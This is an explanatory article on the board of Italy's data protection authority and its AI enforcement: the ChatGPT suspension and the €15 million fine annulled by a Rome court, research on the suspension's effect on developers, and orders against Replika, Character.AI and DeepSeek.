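# The board of Italy's data protection authority and its actions on AI

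## Who leads the Garante, and what can its board do?

The Garante per la protezione dei dati personali is Italy's independent data protection authority. Italians often call it the Garante Privacy, or simply the Garante. Italy's first privacy law created it in 1996. It oversees how companies and public offices use personal data, mainly under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). A board of four members (the *collegio*) heads the authority and takes its formal decisions, while a permanent staff investigates.

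Data protection law applies to AI systems because developers train models on personal data and chatbots collect more of it from their users. The Garante suspended ChatGPT in March 2023 and fined its maker, OpenAI, €15 million in December 2024, but a Rome court annulled the fine in March 2026. In 2025 the Garante blocked the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek and fined the company behind Replika, a companion chatbot. Members of the Garante's board have been under criminal investigation since January 2026.

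### How Parliament fills the board

Article 153 of the Italian privacy code, which the legal website Bosetti e Gatti reproduces, sets the rules for the board. The Chamber of Deputies and the Senate each elect two members. Candidates respond to a public notice, and their CVs go online before the vote. Candidates must offer guarantees of independence and have proven experience in data protection, particularly in law or computing. The four members then choose a president and a vice president from among themselves.

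Board members serve a single seven-year term, so they cannot hope for reappointment by the parties in Parliament. While in office, they may not practise a profession, do consulting work, even unpaid, or hold elected office. For two years after leaving, they must stay out of proceedings before the Garante.

Alongside these safeguards, the code prescribes a voting rule that favours party nominees. Under this "limited vote", each member of Parliament names one candidate although two seats are open, and the two candidates with the most votes win. Any bloc with just over a third of the votes can therefore take a seat whatever the majority wants, and no candidate needs majority support. In 2020, the Senate elected Agostino Ghiglia with 123 votes and Pasquale Stanzione with 121, each less than 40% of those entitled to vote. The Chamber elected Guido Scorza with 237 and Ginevra Cerrina Feroni with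 209, or between 33% and 37%. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Report case, Privacy Guarantor President Stanzione* reports that Senator Dario Parrini cited these figures when arguing for a three-fifths threshold, like the one for the constitutional judges whom Parliament elects.

The new board first met on 29 July 2020 and unanimously elected Stanzione president and Cerrina Feroni vice president, according to Blitz Quotidiano's *Garante della privacy, Pasquale Stanzione eletto nuovo presidente*. Stanzione, born in 1945, had been a professor of private law at the University of Salerno for more than forty years and dean of its law faculty, according to Grenadine's *Pasquale Stanzione*, a conference speaker profile. Cerrina Feroni is also a law professor. Ghiglia is a jurist and former member of Parliament who had held senior posts in the public and private sectors. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre's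 *The Italian Data Protection Authority* describes Scorza as a lawyer, journalist and university lecturer who specialised in the law of new technologies. In a statement quoted in Il Sole 24 Ore's *Privacy Guarantor resigns Guido Scorza member of the authority*, he later wrote that he had dreamt of the job since meeting Stefano Rodotà and Giovanni Buttarelli, who had worked on the 1996 law.

The Italian press usually assigns each member to a party. It treats Stanzione as the choice of the centre-left Democratic Party and Scorza as that of the Five Star Movement, the two main parties in government in 2020. It treats Cerrina Feroni as a nominee of the right-wing League and Ghiglia as a nominee of Brothers of Italy, the party of the current prime minister, Giorgia Meloni. These labels became part of a political dispute in November 2025, when the Democratic leader, Elly Schlein, demanded that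 the whole board resign and spoke of its "strong permeability to politics", as Il Sole 24 Ore's *The controversy* reported. Meloni replied that the opposition had appointed the board, according to QdNapoli's *Scontro politico sul Garante della privacy* (2025). Her reply was about half right. The opposition parties of 2025 governed in 2020, but the limited vote gave the right two of the four seats.

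Scorza's resignation in January 2026 left the board with three members, Stanzione, Cerrina Feroni and Ghiglia. On 2 July Stanzione was still urging Parliament to elect a successor to Scorza, Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Privacy* reported. The same three met on 14 July, and the board appears to be unchanged in December 2026. Its seven-year term, counted from its first meeting, ends in late July 2027. In *2025 annual report of the Italian Data Protection Authority* (2026), the law firm ADVANT Nctm expected the July 2026 annual report to be this board's last.

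### From complaint to decision

The Garante can open a case after a complaint from a person whose data are involved, after a tip-off from anyone, or on its own initiative. A complaint should lead to a decision within nine months, or twelve if the inquiry is difficult. The staff question the company, gather documents and sometimes inspect its premises. If they think a fine may be due, they notify the company of the alleged breaches, and it has thirty days to send a written defence and ask for a hearing. They can skip this step when giving notice would defeat the purpose of the measure, so an urgent order can reach a company before it has had a chance to respond.

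The file then goes to the secretary general, who runs the staff and prepares the board's work but is not a board member. Fabio Mattei held this post at the time of the ChatGPT order, and Luigi Montuori holds it in 2026. The secretary general submits observations to the board, and one member, the rapporteur, presents the case to the others. The board then votes, and the president's vote decides a tie. A full board of four can split evenly, but with one seat vacant, the three remaining members can tie only if one abstains, so the president's casting vote is less likely to matter.

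One example of a board decision is Garante Privacy's *Parere su uno schema di decreto legislativo di adeguamento della normativa interna* (2026), an opinion adopted on 14 July on a draft AI decree. It lists who attended and refers to the secretary general's observations. Stanzione signed it as president and rapporteur, and Montuori signed as secretary general. It includes no vote tally or separate opinion, so readers cannot tell whether any member disagreed.

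According to the Garante's *Relazione sull'attività 2025*, the board took 807 decisions in 2025, an average of more than fifteen a week. At that pace, its four members can hardly have studied every file in depth, and in routine matters the staff and the rapporteur probably determine most of the outcome. The Garante also adopted 506 corrective or punitive measures, carried out 130 inspections, and responded to 4,288 complaints and 145,846 tip-offs. It collected over €37 million in fines, which can include fines imposed in earlier years. AI was a small part of this work, alongside telemarketing, health records and cameras in shops.

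The president can also act alone. Under the Garante's internal regulation of 2000, he may take a measure normally reserved for the board if the matter is urgent and the board cannot meet in time. The board must then ratify the measure at its next meeting, within thirty days at most. Otherwise, the measure is treated as if it had never taken effect. This power suits emergencies, but it lets the president stop a service for weeks before the board votes. Stanzione used it to suspend ChatGPT in March 2023.

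Companies can challenge the Garante's decisions in the ordinary civil courts. A judge can re-examine both the facts and the law, and can annul a fine.

### Orders, fines and the one-stop-shop

Article 58 of the GDPR gives every national authority the same powers. The mildest is a warning that a planned use of data would probably break the rules. In 2025, the Garante warned users of services such as Grok, ChatGPT and Clothoff that using them to make fake images or recordings of other people might be illegal. A reprimand is a formal criticism of a breach that has already happened. A corrective order requires a company to make changes by a deadline, such as rewriting its privacy notice, checking users' ages or deleting data.

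A more drastic measure is the provisional limitation, an order under Article 58(2)(f) that temporarily forbids a company to process the data of people in Italy. The press usually calls it a ban or block. Italian law allows the Garante to issue one before an inquiry is over, as it did in October 2025 against the British Virgin Islands company that runs Clothoff, an app that generates fake nude images of real people. A chatbot can hardly answer a question without processing what the user typed, so a company that obeys the order will normally have to withdraw the service in Italy. The order does not itself cut off a website, so if the company ignores it, the Garante has to look for another way to stop the processing.

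Fines have two ceilings. The higher one is €20 million or 4% of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater. It applies to disobeying an order and to breaches of people's rights or the GDPR's basic principles, including using personal data without a legal basis (a ground the GDPR accepts, such as consent or legitimate interest). For breaches of more organisational duties, such as keeping data secure, the ceiling is €10 million or 2%. Under the higher ceiling, a company with a turnover of €100 million risks a fine of up to €20 million, because 4% would be only €4 million. For a company with a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum is €80 million.

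A company's location determines whether the Garante can use these powers by itself. Under the GDPR's one-stop-shop, a company established in the EU deals mainly with the authority of the country where it has its main establishment. This lead authority runs the company's cross-border cases, and the other authorities can comment on or object to its draft decisions. A company with no establishment in the EU has no lead authority, so each national authority can pursue it separately.

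Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, has no EU office, so each national authority can act against it. The Garante fined it €20 million in March 2022, and the Greek and French authorities also fined it. TikTok's main EU establishment is in Ireland, so the Irish authority leads on its cases. The Garante can still act when people's rights are in urgent danger, but only within Italy and for at most three months. It used this power in January 2021, when it ordered TikTok to limit its data processing after the death of a girl in Palermo. OpenAI had no EU establishment when the Garante suspended ChatGPT, but it has since set one up in Ireland, so the Irish authority now leads on its cases.

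### What the board wanted from the AI Act

Stanzione talks about AI as a question of power at least as much as privacy. In his speech to Parliament on 2 July 2026, he called it the "new infrastructure of power" and the main ground of geopolitical competition, as Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI* reported. He also argued that democracies fight information wars at a disadvantage because, unlike autocracies, they have to protect pluralism and so cannot let algorithms manipulate what people read without betraying themselves.

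He was more concrete before two committees of the Chamber later that month. In *Audizione del Presidente del Garante per la protezione dei dati personali* (Stanzione, 2026), he said the core of AI is automated decisions based on personal data, which data protection law already covers. He said people have a right to meaningful information about the logic of such a decision, and a human being must be able to check and overrule it. He added that the data must be accurate and representative, since a system that learns from biased data will reproduce the bias.

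The EU's AI Act, which sets requirements for AI systems according to their risk, lets each member state choose its supervisors. In March 2024, the Garante wrote to Parliament and the government to propose itself for the role, arguing that it already had the necessary expertise and independence. Garante Privacy's *Press Room* lists the letter.

Parliament chose other bodies instead of the Garante to oversee AI. Article 20 of Italy's AI law, Law 132 (Gazzetta Ufficiale, *Legge 23 settembre 2025, n. 132*, 2025), names two agencies that answer to the government. The Agency for Digital Italy (AgID) approves and monitors the bodies that certify AI systems. The National Cybersecurity Agency (ACN) supervises systems on the market and can carry out inspections and impose penalties. The financial regulators handle high-risk AI in their own sectors.

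This choice is defensible, since much of the AI Act is product regulation and concerns testing, documentation and technical standards more than privacy. But it makes supervision less independent and leaves many companies with two supervisors for the same chatbot. Stanzione told the committees that giving his authority the general role would have been simpler and reduced paperwork.

The Garante kept one area, because the AI Act itself names data protection authorities for it. Under Article 74(8), it supervises high-risk systems in law enforcement, border control, justice and democratic processes such as elections. The decree that sets out each authority's powers was still a draft in July 2026, and the board gave it a favourable opinion with conditions. The board wanted the power to issue guidelines in its own area, a power the draft gave to the other authorities. It also wanted a part in the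 national test environment for new AI systems whenever a project involves personal data.

The other complaint was that the draft provided no new funds for anyone. Stanzione said the gap between the Garante's duties and its staff was "dramatic" and growing, and that its staff was very small even compared with those of its counterparts in other EU countries.

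## Why was ChatGPT suspended, and why was OpenAI's fine annulled?

On 20 March 2023, a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. It could also have revealed names, email addresses, and the last four digits and expiry dates of subscribers' credit cards. OpenAI took the service offline while it fixed the bug, which may have affected 440 users in Italy. The Garante per la protezione dei dati personali learned of the breach from the press and opened an inquiry on its own initiative, according to its *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the decision that later closed the case.

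Within ten days the inquiry had grown from the breach to ChatGPT as a whole. On 30 March Stanzione used the president's urgent powers to impose a provisional limitation on OpenAI's processing of the data of people in Italy. He gave four concerns:

- OpenAI did not properly inform users, or other people whose data it had collected, about what it did with the data.
- It had no apparent legal basis for training its models on personal data.
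- ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about real people, which meant that OpenAI was processing inaccurate data.
- Nothing checked users' ages, although OpenAI offered the service only to people over 13, so children could receive unsuitable answers.

These problems had all existed since OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and none came from the bug. They affected people across the EU as much as in Italy. OpenAI responded to the order by suspending access from Italy (PPC Land, *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close*, 2026).

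### The conditions for ChatGPT's return

On 11 April the board agreed to lift the limitation if OpenAI took nine measures, most of them by the end of the month. Among other things, OpenAI had to publish a notice explaining how it trained its models on personal data, and show it to people in Italy before they signed up. It had to let people object to the use of their data for training, even if they had never used ChatGPT. It also had to correct false information about people on request, or delete their data if correction was technically impossible.

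The board also told OpenAI to stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data. OpenAI could instead rely on consent or on legitimate interest, which lets a company use data without asking if people's rights do not outweigh its reasons. OpenAI had to ask all users in Italy their age as soon as the service returned, and introduce a system to verify it by 30 September. It also had to run a campaign by 15 May on Italian radio and television, in newspapers and online, after agreeing the content with the Garante. The campaign had to tell people that OpenAI had probably collected their data for training and that they could have it deleted.

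ChatGPT came back on 28 April, after about four weeks. That day OpenAI told the Garante that it had published the notice, chosen legitimate interest as its legal basis, and created forms for people who wanted to object or opt out. Its answers on accuracy and age checks were weaker. It was still researching how to correct false statements, and meanwhile offered people a form and an email address. To check ages, it relied on new users to give their date of birth and on those between 13 and 17 to confirm that a parent had agreed. In September OpenAI chose a company called Yoti to verify ages from identity documents or estimate them from selfies with an average error of 1.79 years.

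OpenAI and the Garante disagreed over the information campaign. In May OpenAI reported that it had arranged a newspaper interview with its chief technology officer, Mira Murati, placed notices in two newspapers, put up a web page and begun work on a video. The Garante objected that OpenAI had not agreed any of this with it beforehand. OpenAI then offered messages on national radio and television, but in June the Garante judged the plans unlikely to reach enough people and refused to let OpenAI use its logo. This disagreement later accounted for more than a third of the fine.

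Even so, the order changed the product quickly. The law professor Theodore Christakis argues in *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (Cross-Border Data Forum, 2026) that OpenAI introduced the notice, the opt-out and the age checks because a regulator forced it to. The timing in Italy supports this, since the service returned on the day OpenAI reported the changes. The Garante's influence on OpenAI's later decisions in Europe is harder to judge, because several other authorities opened investigations that spring.

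### What the suspension cost software developers

Italy's sudden loss of ChatGPT gave economists a natural experiment. They could compare how activity changed in Italy with how it changed in similar countries over the same days. This method, called difference-in-differences, cancels out anything that affects all the countries equally. The studies use public activity on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code.

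The earliest result comes from *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), which compared over 8,000 developers in Italy, Austria and France. It found that Italian developers' output fell by around 50% in the first two business days of the suspension and then recovered. The study measured output by whether a developer published a finished version of a program, which only 2.4% did on an average day. The drop appeared only among developers who listed an employer or other organisation, and broader measures of activity showed no significant change.

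A year later, the same economists replaced that paper with a larger one that reached a different conclusion. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) covered more than 36,000 users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain over four working days before the suspension and four after it. It found no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of Italian users' work. But Italians became less likely to close "issues", the reported bugs and tasks in a project. The probability of closing one on a given day fell by about 0.45 percentage points, from an average of 1.4%.

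Less experienced users, whom the economists identified by accounts opened in 2017 or later, did slightly better without ChatGPT. The share who produced something on a given day rose by about 2 percentage points from an average of 23%, though this result was only weakly significant. There was stronger evidence that project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that beginners may have lost time on wrong answers they could not recognise, but allow that ChatGPT may simply have distracted them. Searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can hide a user's location, jumped in Italy after the order, and other AI coding tools remained available. The study therefore measures the effect of making ChatGPT harder to reach rather than the effect of removing all AI assistance.

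The suspension's harm appears larger when measured over a longer period. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) studied 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal for eight weeks before the suspension, four during it and four after it. Losing ChatGPT reduced productivity by 6.4%, based on counts of new projects, code contributions and proposed changes. Developers' use of new programming languages fell by 8.4%. When access returned, activities such as reviewing other people's code and discussing problems rose by 9.6%.

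The two studies' results differ most for beginners, who gained the most productivity from ChatGPT in the longer study. Bonabi and colleagues attribute the difference to the length of the observation period, since software projects take weeks and a four-day study can miss most of the effect. This is plausible, and their estimate is probably the better guide to the effect of a month without ChatGPT. However, unrelated differences between countries are also more likely to affect the result over a longer period. Both studies cover only public code by one professional group, so neither shows how much the suspension harmed Italy as a whole, or whether the gain in privacy was worth it.

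### The €15 million fine

The Garante continued its inquiry after ChatGPT returned. It sent OpenAI two sets of questions in 2023 and notified the company of the alleged violations on 26 January 2024. OpenAI replied in writing in March and at a hearing in April. The board adopted decision 755 on 2 November 2024, with all four members present and Cerrina Feroni as rapporteur.

The Garante per la protezione dei dati personali found five violations and divided the fine into three parts. It imposed €9 million for three violations together, because it regarded them as parts of the same conduct:

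- OpenAI could not show that it had chosen a legal basis before it began training on personal data. This is narrower than a finding that no legal basis was available. The Garante left open whether legitimate interest could justify the training.
- OpenAI had not properly explained the training, especially to people who did not use ChatGPT and had no reason to expect that it was collecting their data.
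- It had launched the service without a system for verifying users' ages.

The Garante fined OpenAI a further €5.68 million for failing to carry out the information campaign as ordered, and the remaining €320,000 for failing to notify it of the March 2023 breach. It treated the failure to notify as minor because few people were at risk and OpenAI had acted quickly. OpenAI had reported the breach, but to an authority that had no power over the case at the time.

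OpenAI argued that it was a small research organisation that had not expected to run a popular consumer service, and that it had improved its practices as ChatGPT grew. The Garante replied that a company must comply before it starts using personal data, however successful its product becomes. It found OpenAI seriously negligent, noting that ChatGPT had 1.8 million monthly users in Italy in March 2023 and that the training data might include information about almost anyone in the country. It treated OpenAI's later improvements as a mitigating factor. The total fine was 1.58% of OpenAI's 2023 turnover of about €948 million, below the 4% maximum of about €38 million.

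The decision also ordered a new six-month information campaign on radio, television, newspapers and the internet, with content the Garante would approve in advance. The campaign had to explain how ChatGPT works, how OpenAI used personal data for training, and how people could object or have their data deleted.

The Garante did not fine OpenAI over one of its four original concerns, the accuracy of ChatGPT's statements about people. It referred that question to Ireland's Data Protection Commission, along with other problems it considered ongoing. It kept responsibility for the violations it considered finished, and this division later determined the outcome of the court case.

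OpenAI could have settled by paying half the fine within sixty days, but it challenged the decision before the Court of Rome. Its appeal automatically suspended the information campaign. On 21 March 2025 the court also suspended payment of the fine, on condition that OpenAI provide a bank or insurance guarantee for the full €15 million, which meant the Garante could still collect if it won.

### Why the court annulled the decision

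The central question in the dispute was when OpenAI became established in the EU. It incorporated its Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, four days after the breach and six days before the Garante's urgent order. But the Irish authority recognised that company as OpenAI's EU establishment only on 15 February 2024. On the same date, OpenAI made the subsidiary responsible for European users' data, as ITPro's *OpenAI's Irish data processing move could ward off regulatory scrutiny* reported. The Garante had notified its allegations twenty days before that date and decided the case almost nine months after it. The privacy notice that took effect on 15 February was dated 15 December 2023, so OpenAI appears to have planned the move before it received the allegations, though well after the inquiry began.

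OpenAI argued that the Garante should have handed the whole case to Ireland in February 2024, when Ireland became the lead authority under the one-stop-shop. The Garante replied that it had to hand over only continuing violations. It said the violations it punished had ended before Ireland took the lead, and that the rules in force when a violation took place should determine who could punish it.

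The Court of Rome (Tribunale Ordinario di Roma, 2026) ruled in OpenAI's favour on 18 March 2026. The GDPR has no explicit rule for a company that opens its first EU establishment in the middle of a case, so the judge, Damiana Colla, relied on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, in which the national authorities coordinate their work. Under that opinion, any pending case passes to the new lead authority, which continues it in cooperation with the others. An authority's power over a case becomes fixed only when it takes a final decision. The opinion is not binding law, but the judge treated it as authoritative guidance. She found that the Garante had opened the formal proceedings lawfully in January 2024 but should have transferred them to the Irish authority as soon as it became the lead authority.

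The Garante had read the same opinion as limited to continuing violations because, according to one paragraph, the questions it addresses "mainly" concern those. The judge rejected this reading, since "mainly" does not mean "only". A company is more likely to move during a long violation than a short one, so the opinion refers to continuing violations more often. She found no legal basis for treating finished violations differently.

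She also saw practical problems with letting the type of violation determine which authority was in charge. A court would have to examine the violation before it could decide whether the authority had any right to investigate it, and one case could be divided between two authorities, as had happened here. In reply to the argument about the rules in force at the time, she pointed out that the facts had changed, not the law, because OpenAI now had an establishment in Ireland.

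The judge then found that the case met none of the exceptions that let a national authority act despite the one-stop-shop, such as those for purely local cases, urgent temporary measures, and cases the lead authority declines to handle. She noted that other European authorities investigating OpenAI had sent their files to Ireland.

The judge annulled the whole decision, including the required information campaign, and released OpenAI's guarantee. Each side paid its own legal costs because the question was new. She did not need to consider OpenAI's nine other grounds, on matters such as the legal basis for training and the size of the fine, so the court did not rule on whether OpenAI had broken the GDPR. It also did not annul the 2023 orders that had led OpenAI to change ChatGPT.

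### Can any authority still judge the launch?

The judgment may have left no authority with power over what OpenAI did before February 2024. *Establish, Then Escape?* (Christakis and Monga, 2026) argues that the court explained how the Garante lost its power over the case, but not how Ireland could have gained it. According to the paper, a lead authority's power comes from the company's establishment in its country, so it does not cover conduct that ended before that establishment existed. If this is right, a company can launch across the EU without an office, open one while investigations are pending, and escape punishment for everything it has already stopped doing. The paper warns that DeepSeek, which has no EU office, could do the same.

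The breach of March 2023 is their best example. OpenAI had 72 hours to report it, and PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026) points out that this deadline passed before OpenAI had incorporated its Irish subsidiary. A definition that the judge quoted also supports their argument. The one-stop-shop applies to "cross-border processing", which the GDPR defines as processing connected with the activities of one or more establishments in the EU. OpenAI had no establishment in the EU when it launched ChatGPT, so it is hard to see how the launch fits the definition.

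Under the court's reasoning, if a pending case moves to the new lead authority and continues there, that authority must presumably be able to judge what happened before it took over. The law firm ADVANT Nctm reads the judgment this way in *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) and expects Ireland to deal with all the alleged violations. But the court's reasoning relies on a non-binding opinion written mainly about continuing violations, where the new authority always has some current conduct to investigate. The judge did not explain why the same reasoning would apply to a violation that was already over.

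Her practical objection is more convincing, because the line between finished and continuing violations is not always clear. The Garante treated the violations behind the €9 million part of the fine as ending on 30 March 2023, when its own order stopped the processing. But ChatGPT returned to Italy a month later, and some of the problems arguably continued until OpenAI fixed them. A rule based only on the date of the final decision avoids such disputes. But it protects people's rights only if the lead authority can and does take over the older violations.

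The Irish authority appears to have made no decision on ChatGPT's launch by December 2026. The Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution for the Purpose of EDPB Guidelines 06/2022* (2025) shows that the authority resolved a complaint from the Netherlands against OpenAI's Irish subsidiary in May 2025, and that the complainant withdrew it. This was an individual complaint, and its settlement was not a judgment on the launch.

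According to the Cross-Border Data Forum, the Irish authority persuaded Meta in 2024 to pause AI training on Facebook and Instagram posts for almost a year. It also went to court to stop X from using Europeans' posts to train its chatbot Grok, and X agreed to stop. These cases suggest that the authority is willing to act against AI companies, but both concerned practices that it could still stop. To punish OpenAI for its conduct in 2022 and 2023, the authority would have to settle the question that the Court of Rome left open.

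The Garante said in March 2026 that it could not decide whether to appeal until it had seen the court's full reasoning, which became public on 28 May. In early June, PPC Land reported that an appeal to the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest civil court, was still only a possibility. No appeal appears to have become public since, so it is unclear whether the annulment is final. Christakis and Monga think the EU's Court of Justice may need to decide the question, and an appeal would let the Italian judges refer it.

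## What became of the orders against Replika and DeepSeek?

OpenAI successfully challenged its fine because it had acquired an Irish establishment before the Garante decided the case. The Garante has also acted against the operators of two chatbots who had not shown that they had an establishment in the EU. Luka Inc., a San Francisco company, makes the companion chatbot Replika, and two Chinese companies, one in Hangzhou and one in Beijing, run DeepSeek.

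### The urgent order against Replika

Luka launched Replika in 2017 and markets it as a way to improve users' emotional well-being, according to Insurance Journal's *Italy’s Data Watchdog Fines AI Company Replika’s Developer $5.6 Million* (2025). Users design an avatar, make it a friend, therapist, romantic partner or mentor, and talk to it by text or voice. The basic version is free, but extras such as voice chats brought in about $2 million a month in early 2023, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Italy bans U.S.-based AI chatbot Replika from using personal data*.

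Press reports about tests of the app drew the Garante's attention. On 2 February 2023 Stanzione used the president's urgent powers, as he would against ChatGPT eight weeks later, to impose a provisional limitation with immediate effect. The order, *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023* (2023), was based mainly on the danger that a chatbot that tries to change people's moods could harm children and emotionally vulnerable adults.

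Nothing kept children off Replika, because users needed only a name, an email address and their gender to register. GALA's *The Italian Data Protection Authority Blocks AI Chatbot Replika*, a lawyers' blog post, reports that even users who said they were minors could keep chatting and might receive sexual content. The Garante also objected that Luka could not rely on a contract as its legal basis for using children's data, because a minor cannot sign one.

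Luka blocked access from Italy and spent the spring asking the Garante to lift the order. In June it offered to stop sexual conversations for users in Italy. They would have a free version and a paid one with romantic content, and the payment card would serve as an extra age check. On 22 June the board agreed to suspend the limitation on six conditions, which it later listed in the Garante's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025). Luka had to:

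- show users in Italy an updated privacy notice before they registered;
- ask for their age on every registration page;
- stop a rejected minor from immediately trying again with another date of birth;
- give users a simple way to see, correct or delete their data, or object to its use;
- plan a system to keep out under-18s, possibly by analysing their language;
- plan a way for users to report inappropriate replies.

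On 14 July Luka told the Garante that it had met all six conditions and would apply the measures when Replika reopened in Italy.

### Why the Garante fined Luka

The Garante sent Luka its formal allegations in February 2024. Luka, which had written to the authority repeatedly in 2023, did not answer the allegations or ask for a hearing. The board adopted its decision on 10 April 2025, with all four members present and Scorza as rapporteur. It judged Luka's practices as they stood on 2 February 2023, the day of the urgent order, so later improvements could not undo a violation.

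The board found that Luka had not identified a legal basis for each of its uses of data. Luka processed users' messages so that Replika could reply, and used short extracts from conversations, along with users' ratings of the replies, to improve the language model behind it. In its July 2022 privacy policy, Luka wrote only that it processed data when the service required it, when users had consented, or when the law otherwise allowed it. Users could not tell which legal basis applied to which use, and Luka gave none for developing the model.

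Luka told the Garante in May 2023 that it relied on its contract with users for the conversations and on legitimate interest for the model. The impact assessment it submitted set out both grounds but had no date, so it did not prove that Luka had chosen them before February 2023. It also lacked the reasoning a company needs to justify relying on legitimate interest. As with OpenAI, the board did not decide whether the grounds themselves could justify what the company did.

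The board assessed Replika's age checks under the rule of data minimisation, which allows a company to process only the data it needs. It reasoned that Luka didn't need children's data because Luka said Replika was for adults. It also found that the lack of an agreed European standard for verifying age did not excuse Luka's failure to check users' ages.

Luka had claimed that its mobile app turned away under-18s even before the order, and that adult content was behind a paywall. The board found that Luka had not checked users' ages at all, but did not explain in its published reasoning why it rejected the claim about the app. The board also dropped the allegation about the legal basis for processing children's data, which had been part of the case for the 2023 order. It reasoned that Luka did not offer Replika to children, so Luka did not need a legal basis for processing that was not supposed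 to happen. This is hard to reconcile with the board's own finding that Luka had processed children's data.

The third group of violations concerned the privacy policy, which Luka published only in English. The policy did not specify how long Luka kept users' data. It excluded children under 13 but did not make clear that the service was for adults only.

The Garante also tested the version of Replika in use at the time of the decision and found that Luka's promised age checks were easy to evade. A child who had lied about their age could later enter their real date of birth in their profile and keep using the app. A rejected user could avoid the 24-hour wait by opening a private browser window and entering a different email address, even one that did not exist. Replika questioned a user's age only after the user clearly said they were under 18. The board gave Luka thirty days to correct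 these faults and the remaining problems with its privacy policy.

The Garante announced in a press release of 19 May 2025 that it had fined Luka €5 million. Luka challenged the decision in court, and the Garante's website still marked the challenge as pending in May 2026. No judgment appears to have become public since, and there is no public sign that Luka has paid.

The Garante left its calculation of the fine out of the published decision while the challenge continues. The €5 million fine is well below the €20 million ceiling, but at Replika's early 2023 rate of revenue it would be more than a fifth of a year's sales, a far larger share than OpenAI's 1.58%.

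When it announced the fine, the Garante also announced a second inquiry, this one into how Luka had developed and trained the model. It asked what kinds of data Luka had used, how it had assessed the risks, and whether it had anonymised the data. Luka says it shuffles the extracts of conversations and removes names, addresses and other identifiers from them. But people tell Replika intimate things, and an extract without a name could still identify the person who wrote it. The Garante does not appear to have announced a result by December 2026.

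In July 2026 the Garante also imposed a €158,000 fine on Character Technologies, the American company behind the AI character service Character.AI, Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor reported. The problems were similar to Luka's, including an inadequate privacy notice and weak age checks, although Character.AI admits minors. The company had also been late to assess the risks and to appoint a representative in the EU. Luka's fine was more than thirty times as large. The violations alone do not explain the gap, but fines also depend on factors such as a company's cooperation and its efforts to limit the harm.

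### DeepSeek's two days with the Garante

DeepSeek became a worldwide success in January 2025, and millions of people downloaded it within days. On 28 January the Garante asked its operators what personal data they collected, from which sources, for what purposes and on what legal basis, and whether they stored the data in China. According to the Garante's *IA* (2025), the regulator also asked what they used to train the system and how they informed people whose data they had collected from the web. The operators had twenty days to reply.

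The companies replied the next day that they had not entered the Italian market and had no plans to, that they had removed the app from the Italian app stores, and that the GDPR did not apply to them. The board rejected this on 30 January in the Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025). The GDPR also covers companies outside the EU if they offer services to people inside it. The Garante had found that the app was gone from Apple's and Google's stores but that the website still worked in Italy. DeepSeek was restricting new registrations, which it blamed on cyberattacks, but existing users could log in as usual.

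A working website alone does not prove that a company offers a service in Italy. In its later Replika decision, the board explained that the company must intend to serve people in the EU, and cited signs such as advertising aimed at them. The board did not apply this test in the DeepSeek order, but its conclusion there is probably still right, because DeepSeek's app had been in the Italian app stores until that week. This contradicts the claim that the company never entered the market.

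The board found that DeepSeek had failed to cooperate and had no representative in the EU. It also found that the company's privacy policy was incomplete, was published only in English, and did not give a clear legal basis for each use of data. The board treated the storage of data in China as a breach of the GDPR's security rules, but gave no reason other than the location. It seems to have written the order in haste, since it dated DeepSeek's privacy policy to 5 December 2025, more than ten months after the order.

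The board imposed a "definitive" limitation on DeepSeek, as the lawyer D'Ottavio also noted in *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation on the processing*. This means that it has no end date, although press reports often describe such orders as temporary. The board nevertheless imposed it urgently, while opening an inquiry that might lead to further measures. The Garante's press release on the order, *Intelligenza artificiale* (2025), called the companies' reply "entirely unsatisfactory". DeepSeek had sixty days to challenge the order in court. It could have argued that the board had declared its conduct unlawful before investigating it properly, but no challenge appears to have become public.

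The practical effect of the order against DeepSeek is doubtful. DeepSeek had removed the app before the board acted, so the order can at most have kept it out of the app stores. The order also required the companies to stop processing data from people in Italy through the website. They risked fines and criminal penalties if they disobeyed, but an Italian authority would find these hard to enforce in China. The order also does not stop people in Italy from downloading the models DeepSeek publishes and running them on their own computers, or from using them through another company.

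The limitation on DeepSeek appears to remain in force as of December 2026. In August the Garante's website still carried the order, with no note of a revocation or appeal, and its press list showed no later announcement about DeepSeek. The Garante does not appear to have published any result from its inquiry.

### Could an EU office help them?

By cooperating with the Garante, Luka gained a way to reopen in Italy after changing its product, but it was also fined. DeepSeek denied that the Garante had any authority over it and has received no fine in Italy, but its ban has no end date. Cooperation can expose a company to a fine because the Garante can more easily complete a case against one that answers its questions.

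Luka also disputed the Garante's authority, but on different grounds. In May 2023 it said it had an establishment in the Netherlands, where staff helped make decisions about its language models and users' data. If so, the Dutch authority should have led the case under the GDPR's one-stop-shop rule. The board rejected the claim because Luka had not named the Dutch company or provided any document proving that it existed. Luka's terms of service described it as a company incorporated in Delaware and operating in San Francisco.

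Luka may therefore still be able to use the argument that won OpenAI its case. If it can prove in court that it had a main establishment in the Netherlands before April 2025, the Court of Rome's reasoning would favour it.

DeepSeek has no EU establishment, but it could open one. In *Establish, Then Escape?*, Christakis and Monga imagine that the company sets up an EU office and has it recognised one month before a national authority issues a fine. Under the Court of Rome's reasoning, that authority would no longer have the power to decide, so a court would annul the fine. The same would apply to every other pending case against DeepSeek, which about a dozen European authorities are investigating in parallel. If Christakis and Monga are right about the limits of a lead authority's power, nobody could then punish DeepSeek for practices it had already stopped.

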